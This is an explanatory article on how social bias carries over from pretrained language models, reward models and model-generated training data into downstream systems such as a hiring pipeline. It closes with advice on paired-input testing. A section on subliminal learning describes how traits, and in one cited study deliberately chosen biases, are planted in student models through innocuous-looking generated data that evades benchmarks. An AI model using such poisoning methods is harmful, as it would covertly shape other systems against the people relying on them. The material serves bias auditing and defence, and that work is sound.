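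In the other task, the model decides whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic. The dataset has just under 130,000 comments, and the test covers 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim". A term's downstream bias is the rate at which the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments containing it, relative to the rate for harmless comments in general. Its upstream bias is the average negativity of the words RoBERTa proposes to complete a sentence about a member of the group the term names.

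The researchers then intervened in four ways. They skipped pretraining and started from random weights. They added random noise to the embedding matrix, the part of the model that turns words into numbers. They applied SentDebias, an algorithm that subtracts bias-associated directions from the embeddings, at up to 50 times its standard strength. Finally, they changed the fine-tuning data by balancing the pronouns within each occupation or by deleting comments that mention a group.

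The first three interventions mostly left the classifiers' bias unchanged, which suggests that it didn't come mainly from the pretrained model. On biographies, the biases of a model without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93 across occupations with those of the ordinary model. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) SentDebias reduced the upstream bias as intended, but the classifier still recognised "he" surgeons about 1.3 times as often as "she" surgeons. On toxic comments, the correlation was lower, at 0.64, and adding noise or omitting pretraining modestly reduced the median bias. The largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

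Before any intervention, upstream and downstream bias did correlate, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for group terms. To find out why, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression across all versions of the model:

log bias(m, y) = β₀ + β₁ · upstream(m, y, s) + β₂ · share(y) + f(s) + c(m)

Here m is the version of the model, y the occupation and s the test sentence used upstream. The share is the proportion of she/her biographies for the occupation in the fine-tuning data, and the last two terms account for differences between test sentences and between versions. β₁ was much smaller than β₂, whereas it should be larger if the pretrained model were the main source of bias. Reducing the upstream score by 0.3, as SentDebias did for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio of true positive rates. A 10% increase in the share of she/her biographies went with a 6.5% increase in that ratio.

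The upstream model mattered more for comments. An increase of one standard deviation in negative sentiment was associated with 3.7% more false flags, while a 10% increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with 6.3% more.

The regression can't fully separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the biographies, because both reflect the same habits of writing about nurses and surgeons. The models without pretraining are better evidence, since they developed nearly the same pattern from the biographies alone.

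Correcting the fine-tuning data did little to reduce the pretrained model's bias. Balancing the pronouns left the pattern of bias across occupations almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.94). Deleting every comment that mentioned one of the groups also had little effect (0.93). Balancing changes how often a pronoun appears, but the remaining biographies still describe men and women differently. Deletion is more thorough, but the pretrained model could classify the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that it had learned this from how people use the word online. The old pattern disappeared only when they deleted all mentions and also skipped pretraining (a correlation of 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

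For toxic comments, either source could produce much of the bias without the other. A model that started with random weights learned it from the fine-tuning data, and a pretrained model acquired it from pretraining when the fine-tuning data never mentioned the group. Experimenters who remove one source at a time will therefore see little change and may wrongly conclude that the source had no influence. For the same reason, a system's owner can't remove an inherited bias by leaving a group out of the fine-tuning data.

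### Earlier evidence on both sides

Doubts about intrinsic scores go back to Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They studied word embeddings with the most common intrinsic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as male and female words, WEAT compares average similarities:

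s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

The intrinsic bias measure subtracts the total for one set of target words, such as words about family, from the total for another, such as words about careers. The researchers made some embeddings more biased and others less biased, then trained hundreds of models on them. They measured the resulting bias in hate speech detection and in *coreference resolution*, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The intrinsic and extrinsic scores correlated moderately well in a handful of conditions, but in most they correlated negatively or not at all. The embeddings stayed frozen while the task models trained, so changes to them can't explain the result.

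However, the two scores often concerned different stereotypes. One WEAT test measures the association of men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the coreference test is about jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, corrected this mismatch by taking the intrinsic test's words from the downstream data. They found moderate to high correlations with some downstream measures and little or none with others, so the mismatch was only part of the problem. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 newer language models and found that the scores need not correlate even after corrections for mismatched metrics and noisy test data. But, as Katô and Miyao point out, none of the 19 had been debiased,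 and their levels of bias may have been too similar for a correlation to show.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided debiasing methods that subtract a gender direction. Such methods leave a word's neighbours unchanged, so they may improve the bias score without changing much downstream. SentDebias works by a similar subtraction, so its failure is weaker evidence against transfer than the results without pretraining are.

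Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) report more favourable evidence in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with a method that reduces bias, then discarded its final classification layer and fine-tuned the rest on a second task without further correction. If fine-tuning overwrote everything, the second round would erase the correction.

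The table gives results for two collections of online posts, one from Gab and one from the forum Stormfront. Each number is the sum of the gaps between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better.

| Training | Gab posts | Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Related task first, without correction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Related task first, with correction | 12.2 | 6.9 |
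| Final task only, with correction during it | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Part of the correction survived, but most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from earlier training on a related task, with or without a correction. Correcting the model during the final task worked much better. In coreference resolution, starting from a corrected model gave a gap of 9.3 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. This was worse than the 8.0 from ordinary fine-tuning, though better than the 10.5 from an uncorrected model trained on the same earlier task. Jin and colleagues also tried freezing the corrected part of the model to protect it, but bias increased in two of the three settings they tested. Accuracy also fell.

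Transfer was much stronger in a study of text summarisers by Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*. They replaced each person's name in Wikipedia biographies with one from another country and changed nothing else. When the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, a fine-tuned version of BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the text said he was from France. BART made this kind of error in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas.

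For the intrinsic measure, the researchers asked the pretrained model to complete "[Name] is a citizen of" and counted how often it chose the country the name came from. The rank correlation between this score and the error rate across countries ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, depending on the model and the fine-tuning data. Names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, with error rates of 32% for Vietnam and 2% for France, so memorised biographies are not the main explanation.

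Ladhak and colleagues found that the choice of model and fine-tuning method changed the overall error rate, but errors were most common for Asian names in every case. Fine-tuning only a small set of parameters, known as an adapter, reduced the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. Fine-tuning only the last layer reduced it to 4.6% but made the summaries somewhat worse. PEGASUS, a summariser that mostly copies phrases from the article, made far fewer errors than BART.

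Similar evidence comes from other settings. Feng, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) traced political opinions from training data into language models and then into the detection of hate speech and misinformation. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that image models also carry biases from the source model into a new task.

### Prompted models

Most of the studies above fine-tune their models, but many owners only write a prompt. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four *generative* models, which learn to predict the next word: Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Llama 3. Each test sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to decide which occupation the pronoun refers to.

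To avoid mismatched metrics, the study uses the same measure of bias before and after prompting. For each of 40 occupations, this is how often the model chooses the occupation when the pronoun is male, minus how often it does when the pronoun is female. A model that chose "nurse" for 30% of male pronouns and 70% of female ones would score −40 points. The overall bias is the average of these differences, ignoring their signs. Before prompting, the model continues the sentence. When prompted, it answers a multiple-choice question, with or without a few worked examples.

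The correlation between the two stages was at least 0.94 in all four models. It stayed at 0.90 or above when Llama 3 8B received between 20 and 100 worked examples, even when all the examples contradicted stereotypes. When that model reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation was still 0.98, and the average bias was 34.4 points, compared with 27.8 when it answered directly.

The amount of bias can change greatly even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, prompting reduced the average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 points while the correlation was 0.94. The amount also depends heavily on how clearly the sentence shows who the pronoun refers to. With a direct question, Llama 3 8B had a bias of 48.7 points when the pronoun could refer to either person and 7.3 points when the grammar settled it. This suggests testing résumé-screening systems on cases where the evidence is incomplete,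 since clear cases may show little bias.

Sivakumar and colleagues found weaker correlations for some attributes on a different test, which used questions about people. With a direct question, the correlations for Llama 3 8B were 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. Each figure is based on a few groups and five random repetitions. The age category has just two groups, old and not old, so a correlation near 1 shows little more than that the model favoured the same group both times. The ranking of attributes is therefore much less certain than the result for gender and occupations.

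### Prompts meant to remove bias

*Prompt-based debiasing* means wording the prompt to reduce bias, which requires no access to the weights. Simple instructions had little effect. Telling Llama 3 8B to avoid stereotypes reduced its average bias from 27.8 to 25.8 points at best. Asking it to identify stereotypes or reconsider its answer raised the bias slightly, to between 29.0 and 29.6 points.

Two methods had larger effects. One asks the question with neutral placeholders in place of the original terms, so that the model reasons from the facts, and then asks it again with the original terms. The other states a false counter-stereotype before the question, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table shows the average bias in points, with the correlation to the unprompted model in brackets.

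| Model | Direct question | Neutral placeholders | Counter-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 (0.98) | 5.7 (0.69) | 18.1 (−0.62) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 (0.94) | 6.0 (0.88) | 29.0 (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 (0.97) | 18.0 (0.93) | 15.5 (0.87) |

The counter-stereotype reduced the bias of Llama 3 8B by a third but nearly tripled that of Llama 3 70B, apparently because the larger model followed this false statement and reversed its preferences.

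Sivakumar and colleagues judge a prompt mainly by whether it lowers the correlation, and on that basis they conclude that no prompt works consistently. The placeholder method did reduce the amount of bias in all three models in the table, but it also lowered Falcon's accuracy on unambiguous sentences from 93% to 77% and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about physical appearance from 77% to 59%. A firm could reasonably try such a prompt, but it would have to test the result with its own model and task.

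### Why the correlations do not show cause

Sivakumar and colleagues use the word "transfer" but make no causal claim. Their two measurements use the same weights, sentences and formula, so close agreement between them is partly to be expected. Using a single metric avoids the mismatch in earlier studies, but it also makes the two tests less independent.

Upstream and downstream bias can also have a common cause, and Steed and colleagues explain most of their baseline correlation this way. If both the pretraining text and a firm's past hiring decisions reflect a society with few female surgeons, the two biases will correlate even if neither influenced the other.

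Even when upstream bias causes downstream bias, the correlation between them doesn't measure how much of the bias remains after adaptation. If the biases for four jobs were 40, 20, −20 and −40 points before adaptation and 4, 2, −2 and −4 afterwards, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though 90% of the bias had gone. A low correlation doesn't rule out a causal effect either, since the tests may measure different stereotypes. To establish cause, a researcher has to change the upstream model and see how this affects the downstream decisions.

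### Changing the model and measuring its decisions

Arzaghi and colleagues applied *unlearning*, further training that weakens associations a model already has, to three generative models: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. Ordinary unlearning makes the stereotyped answer less probable, but it can go too far. In Gemma, it reduced the probability of the stereotyped answer to zero, so the other answer was always more probable and the gap between the two rose from 0.61 to 1.

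Their own method, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU), adds a penalty for any gap. It minimises the following sum, in which each λ is a weight:

L = −λ₁ · L_unlearn + λ₂ · L_learn + λ₃ · L_gap + λ₄ · L_norm

The first term makes the stereotyped answer less probable, and the second makes the opposite answer more probable. The third is the squared difference between the two probabilities. The fourth penalises changes in how the model handles neutral prompts, so that the model keeps its general abilities. The average intrinsic gap fell from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi, reductions of 85% to 93%.

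The researchers then used the original and corrected models to predict employment, income and credit risk from personal records. In one setting, they kept the language model frozen and fed its output into a simple classifier (logistic regression). In the other, they fine-tuned the model itself. Three models, three datasets, two settings and three fairness measures gave 54 comparisons, and the gap between men and women shrank in 47 of them. The median change was a reduction of only about 5%, with about 6% for frozen models and 4% for fine-tuned ones. Accuracy did not change significantly.

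For the fine-tuned models, significance tests gave p-values of 0.019 for both demographic parity and equalized odds. The p-value for differences in accuracy was 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The tests use only the direction of each change, not its size, and treat the results of three models on the same three datasets as independent. Results were erratic on the credit data, the smallest of the three sets, where the correction increased the fine-tuned Llama's demographic parity gap from 0.050 to 0.118 but reduced Phi's from 0.138 to 0.070.

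The effect was small partly because much of the gap was already in the records. On the income data, logistic regression without a language model had a demographic parity gap of 0.326. The uncorrected language models had gaps of 0.302 to 0.342, so using a language model made little difference to the gap.

The researchers also tried correcting the data by adding a copy of each record with the gender changed. The most striking result came from frozen models on the employment data, where the demographic parity gaps were as follows:

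| Model | No correction | Model corrected | Data corrected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.016 |

Each correction alone had a small effect, but together they removed about four-fifths of the gap. This fits the explanation suggested by the toxic comments, that either the model or the data can sustain a bias when the other is corrected. This combined effect did not extend to fine-tuned models, whose gaps on the same data went from 0.047–0.075 to 0.039–0.074 with both corrections.

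The experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the model and kept the task the same. But FACU also involves extra training, and Jin and colleagues found that extra training can reduce bias even without a correction. A comparison with models that received the same amount of neutral training would show how much of the improvement comes from balancing the genders. Arzaghi and colleagues do not claim a direct relationship between intrinsic scores and downstream fairness.

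### What reconciles the results

Much of the disagreement arises because adaptation methods differ in what they teach the model. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps every association from pretraining, and the prompt affects only how much the model relies on each one. Fine-tuning on 400,000 biographies teaches the model new associations between occupations and how people describe men and women, and the bias test measures those same associations.

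Changing a model's weights is not enough to remove a bias. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changes the weights, but Sivakumar and colleagues found that biases before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.98 in Falcon and 0.99 in Mistral. The average bias fell from 30.9 to 29.5 points in Falcon and from 40.9 to 34.1 in Mistral. Instruction data probably contain little that would change who a model associates with carpentry. Fine-tuning seems to replace a bias mainly when the new data concern the same association, and those data may introduce their own bias.

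The amount of task data should also matter, but none of these studies varied it while keeping everything else the same. An owner therefore can't learn from them how many examples it takes before the upstream score stops being useful.

The effect of the type of model is hard to separate from the effect of how it was used. Most of the evidence against transfer comes from masked models, which were usually fine-tuned as classifiers, and most of the recent evidence for it comes from generative models, which were usually prompted. The kind of output may matter more than the kind of model. The summarisers, which write text, showed strong transfer even after full fine-tuning, and when Arzaghi and colleagues turned generative models into classifiers, correcting the model made only a small difference to the decisions. A model that writes can add details from pretraining that the input never mentioned,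 whereas a classifier chooses between labels that the task data define.

Differences in metrics explain some of the remaining disagreement. Correlations tend to be highest when the two tests are most alike, as with the citizenship question and the nationality errors, and lowest when they concern different stereotypes. Studies also differ in how they define survival. Ladhak and colleagues could halve the errors without changing which nationalities were most affected, a result that would support either side depending on whether survival is judged by the amount of bias or its pattern.

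### Which check suits which adaptation

An upstream bias score is most useful when the system's owner does not change the model's weights and the supplier's test resembles the owner's task. Even then, the score predicts the direction of a bias better than its size.

| Adaptation | Use of the upstream score | Check to make |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Shows which groups and attributes to test first | Change the attribute in real inputs under the final prompt, including unclear cases, and repeat after every change of model or prompt |
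| Frozen model with a trained classifier | Identifies one of two possible sources | Compare groups in the training labels and in the results; try correcting model and data together |
| Classifier fine-tuned on many examples | Weak evidence about the finished system | Compare error rates by group, and test groups that are rare or missing in the task data |
| Model fine-tuned to write text | A warning about details the model may invent | Change names in the source text and count statements the text does not support |

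The hiring firm's last component, the prompted language model, belongs in the first row. If its supplier reports that the model associates managers with men, the firm should expect the same tendency in its own scores and test for it. If the firm later fine-tuned the model on its recruiters' past decisions, it should examine those decisions first. A better upstream score would not make up for recruiters who had rejected qualified women, and deleting women's résumés from the fine-tuning data would not stop the model from using what it learned about women in pretraining. The same question applies to reward models that developers make by fine-tuning a language model.

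The adapted system therefore needs its own bias test, whether the upstream model scored well or poorly. The system's owner has more to gain from asking the supplier for a corrected model when the weights will stay frozen or the task data contain little about the groups concerned. When the task data are plentiful and biased, the evidence favours correcting both the data and the model, then measuring the system's decisions again.

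## Bias passed on through reward models and generated training data

The hiring firm runs three models, but other models may have shaped those three before the firm bought access to them. The supplier of the language model may have used a reward model to score the model's answers during training, or an older model to write some of its training examples. Either would have been used before the first application arrived, and Hong and colleagues would call both static dependencies. Testing each part of the running system can reveal a bias in the language model's scores, but these tests don't cover the earlier model that caused it.

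### How a reward model changes another model

A developer usually makes a reward model from a language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then fine-tunes the model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Training minimises this loss:

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and r the reward model's score. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts need not share a scale.

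Reinforcement learning then trains a language model, called the *policy*, to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If this training worked perfectly, the new policy would be the old one reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

π_r(y | x) = (1/Z_x) · π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

π_base(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, β sets the strength of the reward relative to the penalty, and Z_x makes the probabilities add up to one.

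Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a favourable or an unfavourable assessment of a candidate, and the reward model scores the favourable one 0.2 higher. With β = 1, the probability of a favourable assessment rises from 50% to 55%. With β = 5, it rises to 73%. A small difference in reward can therefore have a large effect on the policy, depending on β, which the buyer never sees.

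The formula also implies that a reward bias changes the policy only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. If the reward model adds 0.2 to every answer when the prompt names a man, Z_x cancels the addition and the policy stays the same. If it adds 0.2 only to favourable assessments of men, the policy becomes more likely to assess men favourably. Because the reward model started as a language model, pretraining can bias the policy through both π_base and r.

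### Reward models differ by base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six came from Meta's Llama 3 family and four from Google's Gemma 2, and they ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

The method uses a reward model to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier applied this method to two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

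For the larger study, the researchers wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation, the main comparison used words from two expert-coded dictionaries instead of whole vocabularies. One dictionary covers *agency*, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("family", "friendship").

When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between averages divided by the spread) were 0.40 to 0.43, which the researchers call medium.

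These preferences are relative, because even the Llama-based models had more words about relationships (communion) than about individual goals (agency) among their top answers. In the full vocabularies, their top ten answers included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

The second dictionary covers five moral themes, and its results are harder to interpret. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher under both questions, which suggests a general tendency to score those words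 highly more than it suggests a moral preference.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The same split between agency and communion appeared in the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, both in their instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained versions before that. Christian and colleagues also ran the policy formula backwards. Any two language models can be treated as a "before" and an "after", and the difference between their log probabilities then acts as the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw difference exaggerates words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it by how probable the word is:

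score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities of a word under the first and second model. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log difference of 6.9 but a weighted score of practically zero. A word that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 has a log difference of only 1.1 but a score of 0.44.

With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of all 85,517 tokens, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers compared, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

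### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference training removes the difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. With one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant until the end.

They then varied the quantity of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference, but more data helped. About 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to reduce the gap substantially, and even that was not always enough. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest quantity tested. Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000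 pairs. That developer used a training method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its values.

The controlled runs varied only the base model, so they are the best evidence that it causes the difference. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Ordinary fine-tuning might remove more of the difference with the same data, but the study did not test this. It also did not train a policy with any of the reward models, so it does not measure how much of the difference reaches a finished assistant.

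### What the value differences imply about social groups

None of the 54 prompts mentions a social group. A reward model that favours "freedom" over "love" has a bias in values, but this alone does not mean that it treats women or any other group worse.

Christian and colleagues cite research showing that recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. If training with a reward model led the hiring firm's language model to favor agentic language, women's scores could fall even if the system never used their gender. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

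Direct tests for group bias give less consistent results. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and AAVE, each paired with the same correct answer. Eight showed a statistically significant difference overall, but the effects were small, and every model favoured standard English on some topics and AAVE on others. Scores averaged 0.43 higher for standard English on algorithm problems and 0.14 higher for AAVE on planning problems. One developer's reward model favoured standard English by 0.41 when built on the basic 8-billion-parameter Llama, and AAVE by 0.19 when built on the instruction-tuned version. A buyer therefore can't infer a dialect bias from the name of the base model.

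Elle also scored single tokens with the method of Christian and colleagues. Tokens found only in dialect texts scored higher than tokens found only in standard English, but the preference was reversed for several kinds of complete problem. One-word tests may be a poor guide to how a reward model scores a full assessment of a candidate. Christian and colleagues report that earlier searches for longer answers gave the same kinds of results as single words, but those searches were about values.

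The clearest evidence that reward training can create differences between groups comes from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* by Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026). They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). To start with as little bias as possible, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations that never refer to a person. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs for which race and gender should not affect the answer, maximising its scores from Skywork, a widely used reward model.

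The answers became more helpful, but differences between groups grew, in yes-or-no decisions and in the tone and content of longer answers. Skywork gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. By the calculation above, this shift would be harmless if it applied equally to all answers, but it was larger for answers the model had written for those same prompts. Training therefore rewarded the model for answering the groups differently.

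Demir and colleagues exchanged the words that identify the group, then compared both groups' answers under the same prompt. This slowed the growth of the differences but did not prevent it. The experiment covers one reward model and one small policy, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Someone with access to a reward model can test it for bias directly. For example, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) adds "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the same answer and compares the scores. Other biases may need different tests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models had biases related to an answer's length and to the writing style of particular models.

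### Traits hidden in generated data

Models also influence each other through the training data they generate. If a model writes résumés for training data and makes all the nurses women, people can notice the stereotype and correct it. But in 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to it. They called this *subliminal learning*.

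Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a *teacher* model an instruction such as "You love owls".
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a *student*, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions.

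The student often names owls more than it did before, although it has trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a model can pass on a preference just by selecting examples from an existing dataset.

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model's preference passed to a student through generated numbers only when the two shared a base model. Their explanation is that a preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, in a way that depends on its weights. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers, training moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. A different model can learn to produce the same numbers through other weight changes, without acquiring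 the preference.

Later work has weakened the claim that a shared base is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
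|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is well above chance in all five rows, but it is much stronger when the teacher and student are the same model. When the student was instead trained to imitate the teacher's probabilities for each next word, transfer between different models was about as strong as within the same model, partly because the probabilities can include those of animal names. A supplier who used this method can't rule out transfer just because the teacher and student have different base models.

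### Competing explanations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a single direction in the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, and the average shift defines a *steering vector*:

v = average of h(with the cat instruction) − h(with a neutral instruction)

Here h is the model's activations on the same prompt. Adding v to the unmodified model makes it favour cats without any instruction. Blank and colleagues found that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

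They also removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, and transfer almost disappeared. When they used the vector in place of the instruction, transfer occurred. This account would explain why a shared base helps, since different models represent cats in different directions. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate steering vectors only when their teachers were steered, not when their teachers were given a written instruction. The interventions are strong evidence for the models and settings that Blank and colleagues used, but the explanation may not apply to others.

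Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, instead attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation. LoRA's addition to the original weights W₀ is a scaled product of two small matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α controls its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

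Feng and colleagues showed that both results depended on the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank. When the rate was suited to each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer without LoRA, so LoRA alone does not explain the effect.

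Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on training favour simple changes to the model, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of number lists. This explanation is still a hypothesis, though it fits their finding that new examples increased transfer far more than repeated ones. Whatever the reason, a dataset that is nearly harmless in one training run can pass on a strong preference in another.

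### Why tests can miss a transmitted trait

Nief and colleagues also found that one student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model biased toward wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) used in training. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9%. An auditor who changes the system prompt could therefore miss most of the effect.

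The student may also acquire a trait slightly different from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared 30 possible answers in each test and found that another answer gained more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 cases. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Testing a student only for the teacher's known bias is therefore too narrow.

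Most of this research concerns models' favourite animals, and Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge the simplicity of such traits as a limitation. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) passed chosen social biases to models through innocuous-looking text, without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. That was a deliberate attack, and it is unknown how often an ordinary model's unintended gender bias spreads this way.

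Suppliers can screen for hidden traits better than buyers can. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the written instruction that makes a dataset most probable under the original model. Their method identified the teacher model's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number data. It requires the dataset and the model's weights, and buyers often have neither.

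### What to ask about a model's training ancestry

A buyer can't inspect models that a supplier used and discarded, but can ask about them:

- Which pretrained model, in which exact version, did you start from?
- Which reward models scored its answers? What was each one built on, and how many preference pairs did its training use?
- Did you run paired tests on the reward model, and on the language model before and after reward training? A difference that appears only afterwards points to that stage.
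- Which models wrote, rewrote, labelled or selected training data, and what instructions did they have? Do any of them share a base with the finished model?
- Did the model learn from another model's text or from its probabilities?
- Did you fine-tune all the weights or use LoRA, with how many examples and which system prompt?
- Do you still have the generated data, and has anyone screened it with more than a word filter?

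As with OLMo 3, the supplier may not know all the answers, and a missing answer is not evidence of bias. But if the hiring firm can't find out which reward model shaped its language model, its tests should cover more than gender and race, including dialect and whether a résumé emphasises achievements or teamwork.

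## Testing the whole system with paired inputs

Scores for individual models can suggest where to look for bias, but they don't show whether the hiring firm would invite Daniel and reject Danielle. To find out, a tester has to put matched applications through all three models and compare the final decisions.

### Choosing the decision and the groups

Before seeing any results, the tester should choose which decision to compare. For the hiring firm, this is whether to invite an applicant to interview. The system also needs clear criteria for that decision. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a clinical AI agent make six yes-or-no decisions about invented patients. The agent was least consistent in deciding whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. A model may interpret such a vague instruction differently on each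 run, which makes a bias harder to detect.

The test also needs a standard for what counts as unbiased. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) defines social bias as a departure from a stated reference, such as equal treatment, national employment figures or a model's own training data. A paired test uses equal treatment, which is a better reference when the inputs differ in names than when they differ in job-related skills. Each additional group requires another full set of runs and adds comparisons that the analysis has to correct for.

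### Building the pairs

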